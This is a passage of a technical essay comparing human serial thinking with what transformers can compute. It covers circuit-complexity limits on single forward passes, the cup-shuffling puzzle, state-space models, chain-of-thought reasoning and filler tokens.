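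Recordings from monkeys come closer to showing a mental program at work. *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning* describes a task in which a monkey had to note the colour of the fixation point, find a marker of the same colour, trace the curve that began there and look at the curve's other end. In another task, the monkey traced a curve first and then searched for the colour it found at the end. The monkey kept its eyes still until the last step, but the experimenters could follow the order and progress of searching and tracing from activity in the visual cortex. The output of one operation determined the starting point or target of the next.

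People's mental operations in these experiments take much longer than one neural step, so far fewer of them fit in a minute than the earlier figure of 12,000 neural steps. At the 38 milliseconds per item of memory scanning, about 1,600 comparisons fit in a minute. If each chained operation takes half a second, only 120 fit. The brain may use a hundred neural steps for each chained operation, so its serial depth in neural steps can be large even when a person's train of thought has few stages.

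### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) measures the slowness of human behaviour in a different way, by estimating how much information people's actions convey. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, because a reader who knows the preceding text can usually guess what comes next. The typist's rate is therefore

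10 characters per second × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister get similar figures for other activities, including memory contests and video games. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times the output. They ask why the brain needs so many neurons to produce so little, and why it seems to pursue only one line of thought at a time.

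The estimated rate depends partly on what counts as output. The typing estimate counts which keys a typist presses but not the exact path of each finger or the adjustments that keep the typist upright. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei has objected that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would give a far higher rate. Zheng and Meister's figure is best understood as an estimate of how fast people make deliberate choices that matter to a task.

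The rate of output also does not measure serial depth, because a low rate is consistent with a long chain of internal steps, a short one or none. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then chooses one of 32 legal moves conveys at most five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, but the choice may depend on hundreds of sequential steps.

### How far ahead people look

Games provide a more direct way to study search. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden et al., 2023) studied people playing a version of four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. The game is too complicated for most people to solve but simple enough for a computer model to imitate their play. The model builds a tree of moves and replies, extends the most promising lines, discards poor ones and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board. Fitting the model to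 each person's choices gave an estimate of how many moves ahead they had looked. Players looked further ahead as they gained experience, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on mobile phones. They also overlooked fewer features.

Such estimates suggest that people look ahead only a handful of moves. They are indirect because the depth is inferred from the model that best fits a person's choices. A player with better intuition about positions can make choices similar to those of a player who searches further, so the researchers also checked the model against other evidence, such as response times and eye movements.

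Looking a few moves ahead can still require a long sequence of thoughts. Suppose that a player considers three moves in each position and looks four moves ahead. The tree contains

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 positions.

A player who examines them one at a time, at half a second each, needs a minute. A machine with enough parallel processors could generate the tree in four rounds and would need a few more to compare the results. Most of the player's 120 steps do not depend on one another. As with memory scanning, the person's chain is longer than the problem requires, so the number of thoughts people have while planning is a poor guide to how much serial depth planning needs. (People reduce the work by ignoring most moves, which is itself a reason why each decision about where to look next may depend on earlier results.)

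Planning may also correspond to observable activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Some neurons there each fire when a rat is in a particular place. When the rat pauses, they sometimes fire in rapid sequence, as if it were running along a path. Neuroscientists call this replay. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024), Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar trained a recurrent network to reach goals in small mazes. At each point, the network could move or spend time on a rollout, an imagined series of moves chosen by its own policy. It received the outcome of the rollout as new input, which could change what it did next.

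The network learned when a rollout was worth the time. It used more rollouts in the situations where people given the same mazes paused for longer, and its rollouts resembled patterns of replay in rats. Replay may also store memories or support learning from past experience, so the resemblance does not prove that rats use it to plan. Like the best game-playing programs, the model combines an amortised policy with search. It shows that a fairly simple recurrent network can learn to search for a variable length of time without a programmer supplying the search procedure.

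### What pen and paper add

By writing down intermediate results, people can complete chains of reasoning that would otherwise exceed their memory. To multiply 347 by 586, someone can work out 347 × 6 = 2,082, then 347 × 80 = 27,760, then 347 × 500 = 173,500, and add the three to get 203,342. Someone doing this mentally has to remember the first result while working out the second and third, but someone using paper can forget it and look it up later. Writing does not shorten the chain, because the number of multiplications and additions stays the same.

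The gain grows with the length of the chain. In Sternberg's first experiment, people failed to recall a list of up to six digits correctly on 1.4 percent of trials, although they had held it for only a few seconds. If every step of a calculation carried the same independent risk of losing something, a chain of 50 steps would survive intact with probability

0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.49,

or about half the time, and one of 200 steps about 6 percent of the time. Written notes reduce this risk and allow the person to go back and find an error. How much people gain therefore varies widely with the task: almost nothing for adding 2 and comparing with 5, a good deal for multiplying three-digit numbers, and for a proof that runs to several pages, often the difference between finishing and not finishing.

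## What can a transformer compute in a single pass?

People who run out of memory can write things down, but a transformer that must answer in the very next token has to do all the work within its fixed stack of layers. Some tasks that look like a long sequence of steps have a much shallower solution, so even a long list of swaps in the cup puzzle won't necessarily be too much for a transformer. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many resources problems require, offers ways to tell which tasks have these shallower solutions.

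### Three classes of problem

In this theory, a circuit is a set of logic gates with wires between them that never form a loop. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which is the circuit's serial depth if each gate counts as one step. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every length takes a whole family of circuits, one for each length n. Theorists ask how fast the size and depth have to grow with n. Three classes of problem matter here:

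- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve if they may use majority gates. A majority gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if more than half of them are 1. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows as the logarithm of n.
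- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a shallow tree of two-input gates can replace a majority gate, and every problem in NC1 is also in P. Most specialists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that even TC0 and P might be equal.

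Tracking the state of a light switch is a problem in TC0. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe a list of 1s and 0s in which each 1 flips the switch and each 0 leaves it alone. Going through n entries in order takes n steps, but the final state depends only on whether the number of 1s is odd. For five entries, a circuit can use majority gates, with some inputs fixed at 0 or 1, to test in parallel whether there are at least one, two, three, four and five 1s. The count is odd if it is at least one but not two, at least three but not four, or at least five. A longer list needs more gates in parallel but no extra depth.

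### Why a stack of layers fits into a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass. They assume that each number in the network has c × log₂ n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant. This is enough for one position to store the address of another, but far too little for one vector to hold a long input.

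The proof converts the network into a circuit, one layer at a time. A number with c × log₂ n bits can take only n^c values, so a table with n^c rows can represent any function of it. For an input of 1,024 tokens and c = 2, each number has 20 bits and the table has about a million rows. A circuit of depth three can look up an entry in this table. The first level of gates negates the input bits, the second finds the matching row and the third produces the output.

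Attention also has to add up n numbers, first to normalise its weights and then to mix the information from all the positions. Majority gates allow each of these sums to be computed at some constant depth, D. Each layer needs three look-ups and two sums in sequence, and preparing the input takes one more look-up, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2D) × L.

The input length n does not appear in this formula. The circuit for a 40-layer model has a depth of 363 + 80D whether the input is ten tokens or a million, though the circuit for a million tokens is far wider. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that one simple procedure can generate the circuits for every length. This rules out unrealistic families in which each length has its own unrelated circuit with answers built in.

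The result depends on the kind of attention and on the precision. Michael Hahn in 2020, and Hao and colleagues in 2022, had already found severe limits for hard attention, in which each position reads only from the position with the highest score. Constant-depth circuits can simulate such networks even without majority gates, and these circuits cannot tell whether most of the bits in a list are 1. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, ordinary attention has the same limits if its precision stays fixed as the input grows. Under some proofs, transformers with unlimited precision are as powerful as any computer, but no physical machine can store numbers that precisely. Merrill and Sabharwal chose logarithmic precision as a more realistic compromise.

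TC0 is a large class that includes multiplying long numbers and sorting lists. The bound also applies only to a single forward pass, because the proof fails once the model can read back tokens it has written.

### Why five cups are harder than a light switch

The final position of a light switch depends only on the number of flips, but the result of the cup puzzle also depends on the order of the swaps. David Barrington proved in 1989 that working out the result of a sequence of shuffles of five objects is NC1-complete, which means that the problem is in NC1 and that a very shallow circuit can translate any other NC1 problem into it. If TC0 circuits could solve the cup puzzle at every length, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1. So unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the cup puzzle at every length.

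Barrington's proof shows how a sequence of shuffles can act as a logic gate. Let X be the shuffle that moves the cups round the places 1→2→3→4→5→1, and let Y be the one that moves them round 1→3→5→4→2→1. The sequence is X, then Y, then the reverse of X, then the reverse of Y. Without X and its reverse, Y and its reverse cancel, and the cups end where they began. The same happens without Y and its reverse. With all four steps, the cups move round 1→3→2→5→4→1. The sequence acts as an AND gate because the cups end in new places only if it includes both X and Y.

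The combined shuffle also cycles the cups through all five places, so after relabelling it can serve as X or Y in a larger gate. Each level of AND gates quadruples the length of the sequence. A circuit of depth c × log₂ n therefore becomes a sequence of at most n^(2c) shuffles, which is polynomial in n. With four cups or fewer, nesting these sequences deeply enough always returns every cup to its starting place, so the construction fails.

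Similar structures appear in more familiar tasks. Merrill and colleagues show how to encode the five-object problem in a list of chess moves that gives only the squares each piece leaves and reaches. A computer program that swaps the values of variables can also encode it, as can a story about five people trading coins. Anyone who could follow all such games, programs or stories could also solve the cup puzzle. The theorem concerns the hardest inputs, so easy examples of these tasks remain easy.

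Many other tasks do have a shallow method. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) considers machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read an input. If such a machine is "solvable", meaning roughly that simple counters and memory cells can reproduce it, then a transformer can simulate it at a depth that does not depend on the number of steps, though the network must get wider as that number grows. Puzzles with up to four cups are solvable in this sense. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, one idealised kind of transformer can track the state of every solvable machine and of no others.

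### A thousand swaps in ten rounds

Tracking five cups seems to need more than constant depth, but it needs far less than one step per swap. The swaps can be grouped in any way as long as their order is kept. For example, swapping places 2 and 5 and then places 1 and 2 turns ABCDE into EACDB. This is the same as a single shuffle that moves the cup in place 1 to place 2, the cup in place 2 to place 5 and the cup in place 5 to place 1. One person can work out this combined shuffle while another combines the third and fourth swaps, and neither needs to know where the cups are.

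With 1,024 swaps, the first round of pairing leaves 512 shuffles, the second leaves 256 and the tenth leaves one. Five cups can be shuffled in only 120 ways, so a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries gives the result of combining any two shuffles. The method combines shuffles 1,023 times in total, but the longest chain of dependent steps is only ten long.

Attention is well suited to this. In round r, each position can read the result stored 2^(r−1) positions earlier and combine it with its own, which then covers the last 2^r swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out a full construction with

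4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers,

where the brackets mean rounding up. It needs 45 layers for 1,024 swaps and 85 for a million, and a 40-layer model has room for 256. A second version repeats the same eight layers once for each round, so one set of weights works for lists of every length. Extra width is a poor substitute for these layers. If the depth stays fixed and the width grows only polynomially, the network remains in TC0.

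Doubling can also be used to determine whether links connect two points in a network. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) showed that a logarithmic number of layers is enough for this task. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, the transformer first records which pairs of points have a direct link. It then finds the pairs at most two links apart, then four, then eight. It can double the distance each time because two points are at most eight links apart if each is at most four links from some point in between. This takes 18 + 2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, so 40 layers can handle 2,048 points.

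The saving in depth requires a lot of parallel work, because the transformer considers every possible midpoint for every pair of points. The construction uses n³ extra token positions, or about 8.6 billion for 2,048 points. Some of its attention heads also read from later tokens, which a standard language model's heads cannot do. The construction proves that long routes do not require equally long chains of steps, but it is hardly a practical way to find them.

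*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends the logarithmic result to a broad class of parallelisable tasks. It also shows that, if a conjecture about parallel computing holds, any transformer of moderate width needs at least a logarithmic number of layers for some of these tasks.

### What trained networks do with shuffles

A proof that suitable weights exist does not guarantee that training will produce them. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models on a million sequences of 100 shuffles to predict the arrangement of three or five objects after each shuffle. Most of their experiments used a version of the open model Pythia pretrained on ordinary text. It has 12 layers, which is far too few to follow 100 shuffles one by one but enough for the seven doublings needed to cover them all.

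To find out which method the models had learned, Li and colleagues ran them on pairs of sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. They copied internal results from one run into the other at various layers and checked whether the answer changed. The part of the sequence that the model had processed grew exponentially with depth, as the pairwise method predicts. Simple classifiers used to predict the arrangement from the model's internal vectors gave the same pattern. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, in which each layer would process about one more shuffle. They add that the pairwise method must produce these patterns, but that the patterns do not prove the models use exactly that method.

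Some models took a partial shortcut by first working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. This rules out half of the 120 arrangements of five objects, because each arrangement can be reached only by an even number of swaps or only by an odd number. The models then used a pairwise process to find the rest of the answer. They tended to do worse on longer sequences than models that used the pairwise method alone. In some cases, the order of the training data was enough to determine which method a model learned.

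Merrill and Sabharwal tested directly how much depth helps. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on shuffles of five objects and recorded the longest sequence on which the best model of each depth was at least 95 percent accurate. The results fitted the line

number of layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8,

so every five layers or so doubled the length that the models could handle. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven shuffles. If both trends continued, the six-layer model would need a width of about 2⁴⁹ to match a 24-layer model on its roughly 300 shuffles.

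### Where pairing seems to fail

For some problems in P, nobody knows a method of even logarithmic depth. The hardest problems in P are called P-complete, and a highly parallel method can translate any other problem in P into one of them. An example is computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, given the circuit and its inputs. If a transformer could solve a P-complete problem with a number of layers that grew as any fixed power of log n, every problem in P would have a similarly shallow solution. Few specialists expect this, but nobody has proved it impossible, just as nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ.

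Some planning problems belong to this group. In a Markov decision process, each action has several possible outcomes with known probabilities, and the task is to choose actions that give the highest expected reward. The standard method works backwards from the end. If V_t(s) is the best expected reward from state s at time t, then

V_t(s) = the maximum over actions a of r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{t+1}(s′),

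where r is the immediate reward, P is the probability of reaching state s′ and the sum runs over all such states. Each time step needs the values from the one after it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best choices in such processes is P-complete. They also proved that the problem becomes easy to parallelise if every action has a certain outcome.

Uncertainty makes pairing difficult because a plan no longer determines a single route. When outcomes are certain, a table of the best reward between each pair of states summarizes the first half of a plan and can be joined to a similar table for the second half. When outcomes are uncertain, the best choices in the first half depend on the value of each possible halfway state, and there are too many combinations of choices and outcomes to list. Planning a drive on empty roads therefore has a shallow solution, but planning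 one that allows for traffic jams may not.

Liu and colleagues prove that some Markov decision problems require serial computation for good decisions, assuming that some problems in P have no highly parallel solution. They also note that a parallel method may still work for most cases that arise in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Both caveats matter a great deal for people, who rarely find the best possible plan.

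Planning can be harder still when a puzzle is given as a set of rules instead of a list of states, because the number of states can be exponential in the length of the rules. Merrill and Sabharwal include general planning of this kind among the tasks a single pass cannot solve perfectly. But the main obstacle is the exponential amount of computation, as Liu and colleagues say of problems outside P. A brain with loops cannot overcome that either, so these problems give no reason to think human search gets its power from recurrence.

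### Not every loop adds depth

In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, simple recurrent networks with one layer learned to combine long sequences of shuffles. Transformers with any fixed number of layers failed once the sequences were long enough. State-space models failed too, which was more surprising because they also have a loop.

A state-space model updates its state by the rule

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t,

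where h is the state, x is the input and A and B are matrices. Unlike the update in an older recurrent network, this one is linear. In two well-known designs, S4 and Mamba, the matrix A is either the same at every step or diagonal, which means that it multiplies each entry of the state separately. Merrill and colleagues proved that such models also stay inside TC0. The state at any time is a sum of earlier inputs, each multiplied by a product of A matrices, and circuits of constant depth can compute these particular products and sums directly. The loop can therefore be replaced by a shallow calculation, however many times the model goes round it.

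Other linear updates do not collapse in this way. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design, multiplies its state by a matrix of the form I − βkkᵀ, where I is the matrix that changes nothing, and the network computes the vector k and the number β from the input. Take k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2. Then

(I − 2kkᵀ)(a, b) = (b, a),

which is exactly a swap of two cups. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* cites a proof that Gated DeltaNet can track the state of any finite machine if β may be as large as 2. Because the updates are still linear, a computer can combine them in pairs during training instead of waiting for each step to finish.

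Nonlinear recurrent networks generally don't allow such grouping, so they are slow to train. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as easy to parallelise as the transformer will have similar limits. Recurrent networks are also more limited in memory. They read each token once and have to keep whatever they will need later in a state of fixed size, whereas attention can return to any earlier token. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a proof that LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, cannot evaluate logical formulas. They also construct a transformer that can evaluate any constant-depth threshold circuit given as input.

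### Unlimited inputs and finite machines

Nearly all these limits depend on unproved beliefs about complexity classes. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first one for multi-layer language models that does not. Their task is a chain of L look-ups, each of which needs the result of the one before. The table for the last look-up comes first in the input and the question comes at the end, so the tokens that describe a table cannot use the results that will determine which entry matters. A small transformer with L + 1 layers can solve the task. One with L layers cannot if

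H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads, d the dimension of each head and p the precision in bits.

The theorem answers a question of principle, but its condition is never met in practice. A model with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers has H × d × p = 65,536. Even with one layer, the theorem would apply only to inputs of at least 65,536¹⁶ = 2²⁵⁶ tokens, and each extra layer raises the required length enormously. The proof therefore does not show that real models must fail at such chains of look-ups, though they may well do so.

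The theorems about TC0 also concern inputs that grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when inputs are short. No brain deals with unlimited inputs either. A person who followed one swap every half second for 80 years, without sleeping, would get through about 5 billion. By the pairwise construction in Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper, a transformer would need

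4 × 33 + 5 = 137 layers

to follow as many, which is not far beyond the hundred or so layers of a large model. It would also need to accept an input of 5 billion tokens, but depth would not be the main obstacle. For this task, a lifetime of recurrence is worth surprisingly few extra layers.

The comparison would be very different for a problem with no shortcut, as the bouncing balls seem to be. Following 5 billion collisions would then take a chain of at least 5 billion steps, and a transformer would need a correspondingly large number of layers. Complexity theory is more useful for estimating how quickly the necessary depth grows than for listing things transformers cannot do. Whether recurrence gives people a large advantage at search depends on how often their searches are more like the bouncing balls than the cups.

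Training can also impose tighter limits than depth does. Li and colleagues found that accuracy was near perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then fell steeply. This also happens on much simpler tasks. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained networks with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 changes to a set of variables, then tested them on lists of up to 64,000. The transformers did not fully learn lists that included swaps, even at training lengths. Gated DeltaNets of the same size learned them fully, and those with β up to 2 remained accurate on lists roughly ten times as long.

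The transformers also became less accurate on long lists in which variables never changed from their first value. In theory, a transformer of fixed depth can handle such lists at any length, so having too few layers cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

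## What does a chain of thought add?

A transformer that writes intermediate text before answering is not limited to a single forward pass. This worked in practice before anyone had a theory of it. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues had language models write out their working on what they called a scratchpad. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8 to 20.1 percent. Also in 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues tested a model with 6 billion parameters on school maths problems. It solved 20.6 percent of them when trained to write the steps and 5.2 percent when trained to give only the answer. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that a few worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without further training, a method they named chain-of-thought prompting.

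### Starting again at the bottom of the stack

Each written token enters the next forward pass at layer 1, so T written tokens and L layers allow a serial depth of order T × L. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the written result to zero.

The number of layers multiplied by the number of tokens can be very large. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions chains of millions of tokens for a single task. In a model with 100 layers, a million tokens allow a serial computation 100 million layers deep.

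A longer prompt adds no serial depth, and written tokens add useful depth only if each one depends on earlier results. A model that writes 50 tokens restating the question has run 50 forward passes but made almost no progress toward an answer.

### From a few steps to all of P

How much a transformer gains depends on how fast the number of written tokens grows with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared transformers that write t tokens with ordinary computers. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer with a tape for memory, can solve in about t steps. Let CoT(t) be the problems that a transformer can solve with about t written tokens. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they proved that

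TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where ⊆ means that every problem in the first class is also in the second. If t may be any polynomial in n, the classes on the left and right both become P. With polynomially many written tokens, transformers can therefore solve exactly the problems in P.

To prove the first half of the result, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. Each token records only the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the earlier moves to work out where the machine is on the tape, then finds the current symbol there by looking up what the machine wrote the last time it was in that place. The second half follows from counting operations. Each of the n + t tokens attends to at most n + t others, so an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in about (n +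 t)² operations.

If t grows in proportion to n, the transformer can follow any machine with a fixed set of states, including the cup puzzle. This takes it beyond TC0, unless TC0 equals NC1. If t grows only as log n, it gains almost nothing in theory. Li and colleagues explain why with a counting argument. If the model writes only 0s and 1s, and may write ten digits for an input of 1,024 tokens, there are only 1,024 possible texts. A circuit can try every text in parallel, keep the one the model would have written and read off its answer. This makes the circuit wider but adds only a constant to its depth, so the transformer stays in TC0.

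That argument is a poor guide to real models. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the number of possible texts rises from n to n¹⁷. This is still polynomial, but it is about 10⁵¹ when n = 1,024. Ten written tokens would also give a 40-layer model another 400 layers of serial depth, which could matter a great deal for a problem of ordinary size.

To prove the result about P, Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention, in which each head divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest. In their construction, heads can read earlier positions but not their own, each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input, and numerical precision grows as the logarithm of n + t. The upper limits hold without this special design. The idealised attention may not be essential, since Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary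 attention and logarithmic precision can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write.

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens, one for the output of each gate. For a circuit that computes "x₂ and not x₁", the transformer first writes the value of "not x₁" and then combines it with x₂. The vector that marks each position in the text also holds the type of the next gate and the addresses of its inputs, so attention can fetch the two input values and the rest of the layer can compute the output. The circuit can be up to T gates deep because each output token goes back into the first layer.

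This construction needs only a constant number of bits per number, with vectors whose length grows as log n. But it allows a different network, with a different circuit built in, for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths. Guhao Feng and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that writing out steps lets transformers solve certain problems they probably cannot solve otherwise. Li and colleagues say one of these problems is P-complete.

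Merrill and Sabharwal warn that such constructions do not show that training will find the right weights.

### The cups, one swap at a time

In the cup puzzle, the natural steps to write are the successive arrangements. If the cups start as ABCDE and the swaps are 2 with 5, 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 1 with 5, the text is

AECDB, EACDB, EADCB, BADCE.

The model needs only the previous arrangement and the next swap to write each new arrangement, so the ten-thousandth step is no harder than the first. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for such tasks represents each of the 120 possible arrangements as a single token. The network counts how many arrangements it has written, uses attention to fetch the swap with the corresponding number, and looks up the resulting arrangement. The same few layers work for a list of any length, but the model has to run once for every swap.

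A model could also use writing and the pairwise method together. Forty layers are enough to combine 256 shuffles, so in principle the model could take the last arrangement it wrote, apply the next 255 swaps in one forward pass and write the new arrangement. A thousand swaps would then take four written arrangements instead of a thousand.

Li and colleagues tested whether writing out intermediate steps helps by training small transformers from scratch on rearrangements of five objects. Some networks learned to give only the final answer, while others learned to write every intermediate arrangement first. Written steps also give a network more to learn from, so a third group had the intermediate arrangements as training targets but could not read them back as input. Only the networks that wrote their steps did well. The others mostly scored about 20 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing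 one of five objects.

The experiments included three other tasks. Two of them, repeatedly squaring a number and evaluating a logic circuit, probably have no shallow solution. Writing out the steps helped a great deal with both, especially in shallow networks, and one layer was then enough for repeated squaring. The third task, finding the remainder when a sum is divided by 7, is in TC0. Shallow networks could do it for lists of moderate length without reading back their intermediate results, although writing out the steps helped on long lists.

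The 20 percent score does not prove that the cup task was too deep for the networks that had to answer directly. The 12-layer models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained a year later could follow 100 shuffles without having to read back anything they wrote. In most of the experiments, those models had the advantage of pretraining on ordinary text. The earlier networks may therefore have struggled as much because training didn't find the right weights as because they had too few layers.

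### How short can a chain be?

Amiri and colleagues studied how long a chain of thought must be in transformers with hard attention, where each head reads only one position. They proved that the number of tokens in the chain must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for four tasks: deciding whether the number of 1s in a list is odd, multiplying two numbers, finding a median and determining whether a route connects two points. Known methods come within logarithmic factors of this minimum.

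The proof for counting 1s fixes a small fraction of the input bits to draw the attention heads away from the rest. Each of the network's internal vectors then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the input. Each written token passes through L layers with H heads each, so fixing another c × H × L bits is enough to determine it. If the chain were much shorter than the input, fixing enough bits to determine every written token, and therefore the answer, would still leave most of the input free to vary. But changing any free bit changes whether the number of 1s is odd, so the answer would sometimes be wrong.

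A similar limit applies to the cup puzzle. Under hard attention, a task that involves tracking a finite-state machine needs either no chain of thought or one that grows in proportion to the input. The cup puzzle needs a growing chain. Writing one arrangement for every 255 swaps is consistent with this, because the number of arrangements still grows in proportion to the number of swaps.

Ordinary attention can average over many positions, so the proof does not apply to it. A transformer with ordinary attention can in theory tell whether the number of 1s is odd without writing out any steps, but training rarely finds such a solution for long lists. Amiri and colleagues cite Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, who trace the difficulty to the fact that every bit affects the answer. A network needs very finely tuned weights to represent such a function, and writing out steps removes most of that need.

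Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on lists of up to 500 bits, with chains of thought that gave the running result after every k-th bit. The networks succeeded only when k was about three or less, so a list of 500 bits needed well over a hundred written results. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, two language models trained to reason in text, also wrote chains that grew at least in proportion to the length of the list. Counting 1s does not need serial depth, yet trained networks depend heavily on written steps to do it. A large benefit from writing steps is therefore weak evidence that a task needs serial depth.

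### Why a row of dots is different

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, give a model extra forward passes without any written reasoning. The dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they carry no information about earlier results to the next pass. Each dot adds another stack of 40 layers in parallel with the existing ones, whereas a written result lets the model continue from where the last stack ended.

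The extra stacks can still be useful. Suppose a model has to decide whether any three people in a group of 20 all know one another. With 20³ = 8,000 filler tokens, it can check one combination at each token and then determine whether any check succeeded. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) generalises this to questions about k items chosen from n, which need about nᵏ filler tokens. In its experiments, transformers learned to solve problems of this type perfectly with filler tokens but failed without them. However, with a polynomial number of filler tokens, a model can still solve only problems in TC0.

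*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) describes how filler tokens can run a circuit. Each gate and each wire has its own token. One transformer layer copies values along the wires, and the next computes the gates. A 40-layer model can therefore run a circuit about 20 levels deep, with its size limited by the number of filler tokens. If precision and vector length both grow as log n, transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. If the precision is constant, they can solve exactly the problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

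Without filler tokens, the constant-precision networks can solve only some of the problems in AC0, because n positions are too few for the larger circuits. This comparison allows a different network for each input length, and London and Kanade's result for networks built by a single procedure is weaker. They also prove that no polynomial number of filler tokens makes up for a lack of layers in every case. For any given depth, networks of some greater depth can solve more problems. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) also finds that polynomially many filler tokens give exactly TC0, and that filler tokens set the width of a computation while repeating the layers sets its depth.

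A network of fixed depth can solve the cup puzzle at any length if it writes out n arrangements. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no polynomial number of dots is enough. Li and colleagues use this difference to explain a test from Wei and colleagues' original work, in which models that wrote dots instead of reasoning did no better than models that answered at once. But those models weren't trained to use the dots, which could also explain the result.

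Training matters even for tasks in TC0. London and Kanade found that two-layer transformers could learn to tell whether a list has an odd number of 1s when given filler tokens, but apparently not without them. In Amiri and colleagues' experiments on the same task, filler dots helped much less than writing out running results, even when there were far more dots than bits.

### Seventeen bits at a time

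The model's choice of token can carry a result, but a choice among 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens carries at most 17 bits. If the top-layer vector that the token replaces has 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, it takes 65,536 bits to store, almost 4,000 times as many. The difference in useful information is uncertain, because much of the vector may be redundant and a predictable token carries far less than 17 bits.

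The effect of this limit depends on how much information the model has to carry from one step to the next. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, which need about 7 bits. Eight cups have 40,320, which need just over 15 bits, so one token can be enough. Nine cups have 362,880, which need about 18.5 bits and therefore two tokens. The order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards needs about 226 bits, or at least 14 tokens. A model can always write more tokens, but each one requires another forward pass.

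The 17-bit limit applies only to what returns to the bottom of the stack, because higher layers can still read results in full from the key-value cache, even if the model hasn't written them out. Wang and colleagues point out that if the lower layers need an unwritten result, the model must either describe it in tokens or compute it again.

Because the model can look back over all it has written, a token doesn't have to contain everything the next step needs. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine, the tape may hold thousands of symbols, but each token records a single change to it. Attention finds whichever earlier change matters. A long text can therefore serve as a large memory even though each token adds at most 17 bits.

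The cache makes this memory faster to use but adds no content, because a computer can rebuild a standard transformer's whole cache from the prompt and the text written so far. Merrill and Sabharwal use this fact to put an upper limit on the memory needed to simulate the transformer. After each token, the simulation can erase everything except the prompt and the written text, then recompute what it needs for the next token.

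### When written steps help and when they hurt

Kurtulush compared direct answers with written reasoning in three open language models from 2024, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The models could use up to 32 tokens for most direct answers, 64 for harder maths and 256 for code, and up to 2,048 for written reasoning. The ranges below cover the three models.

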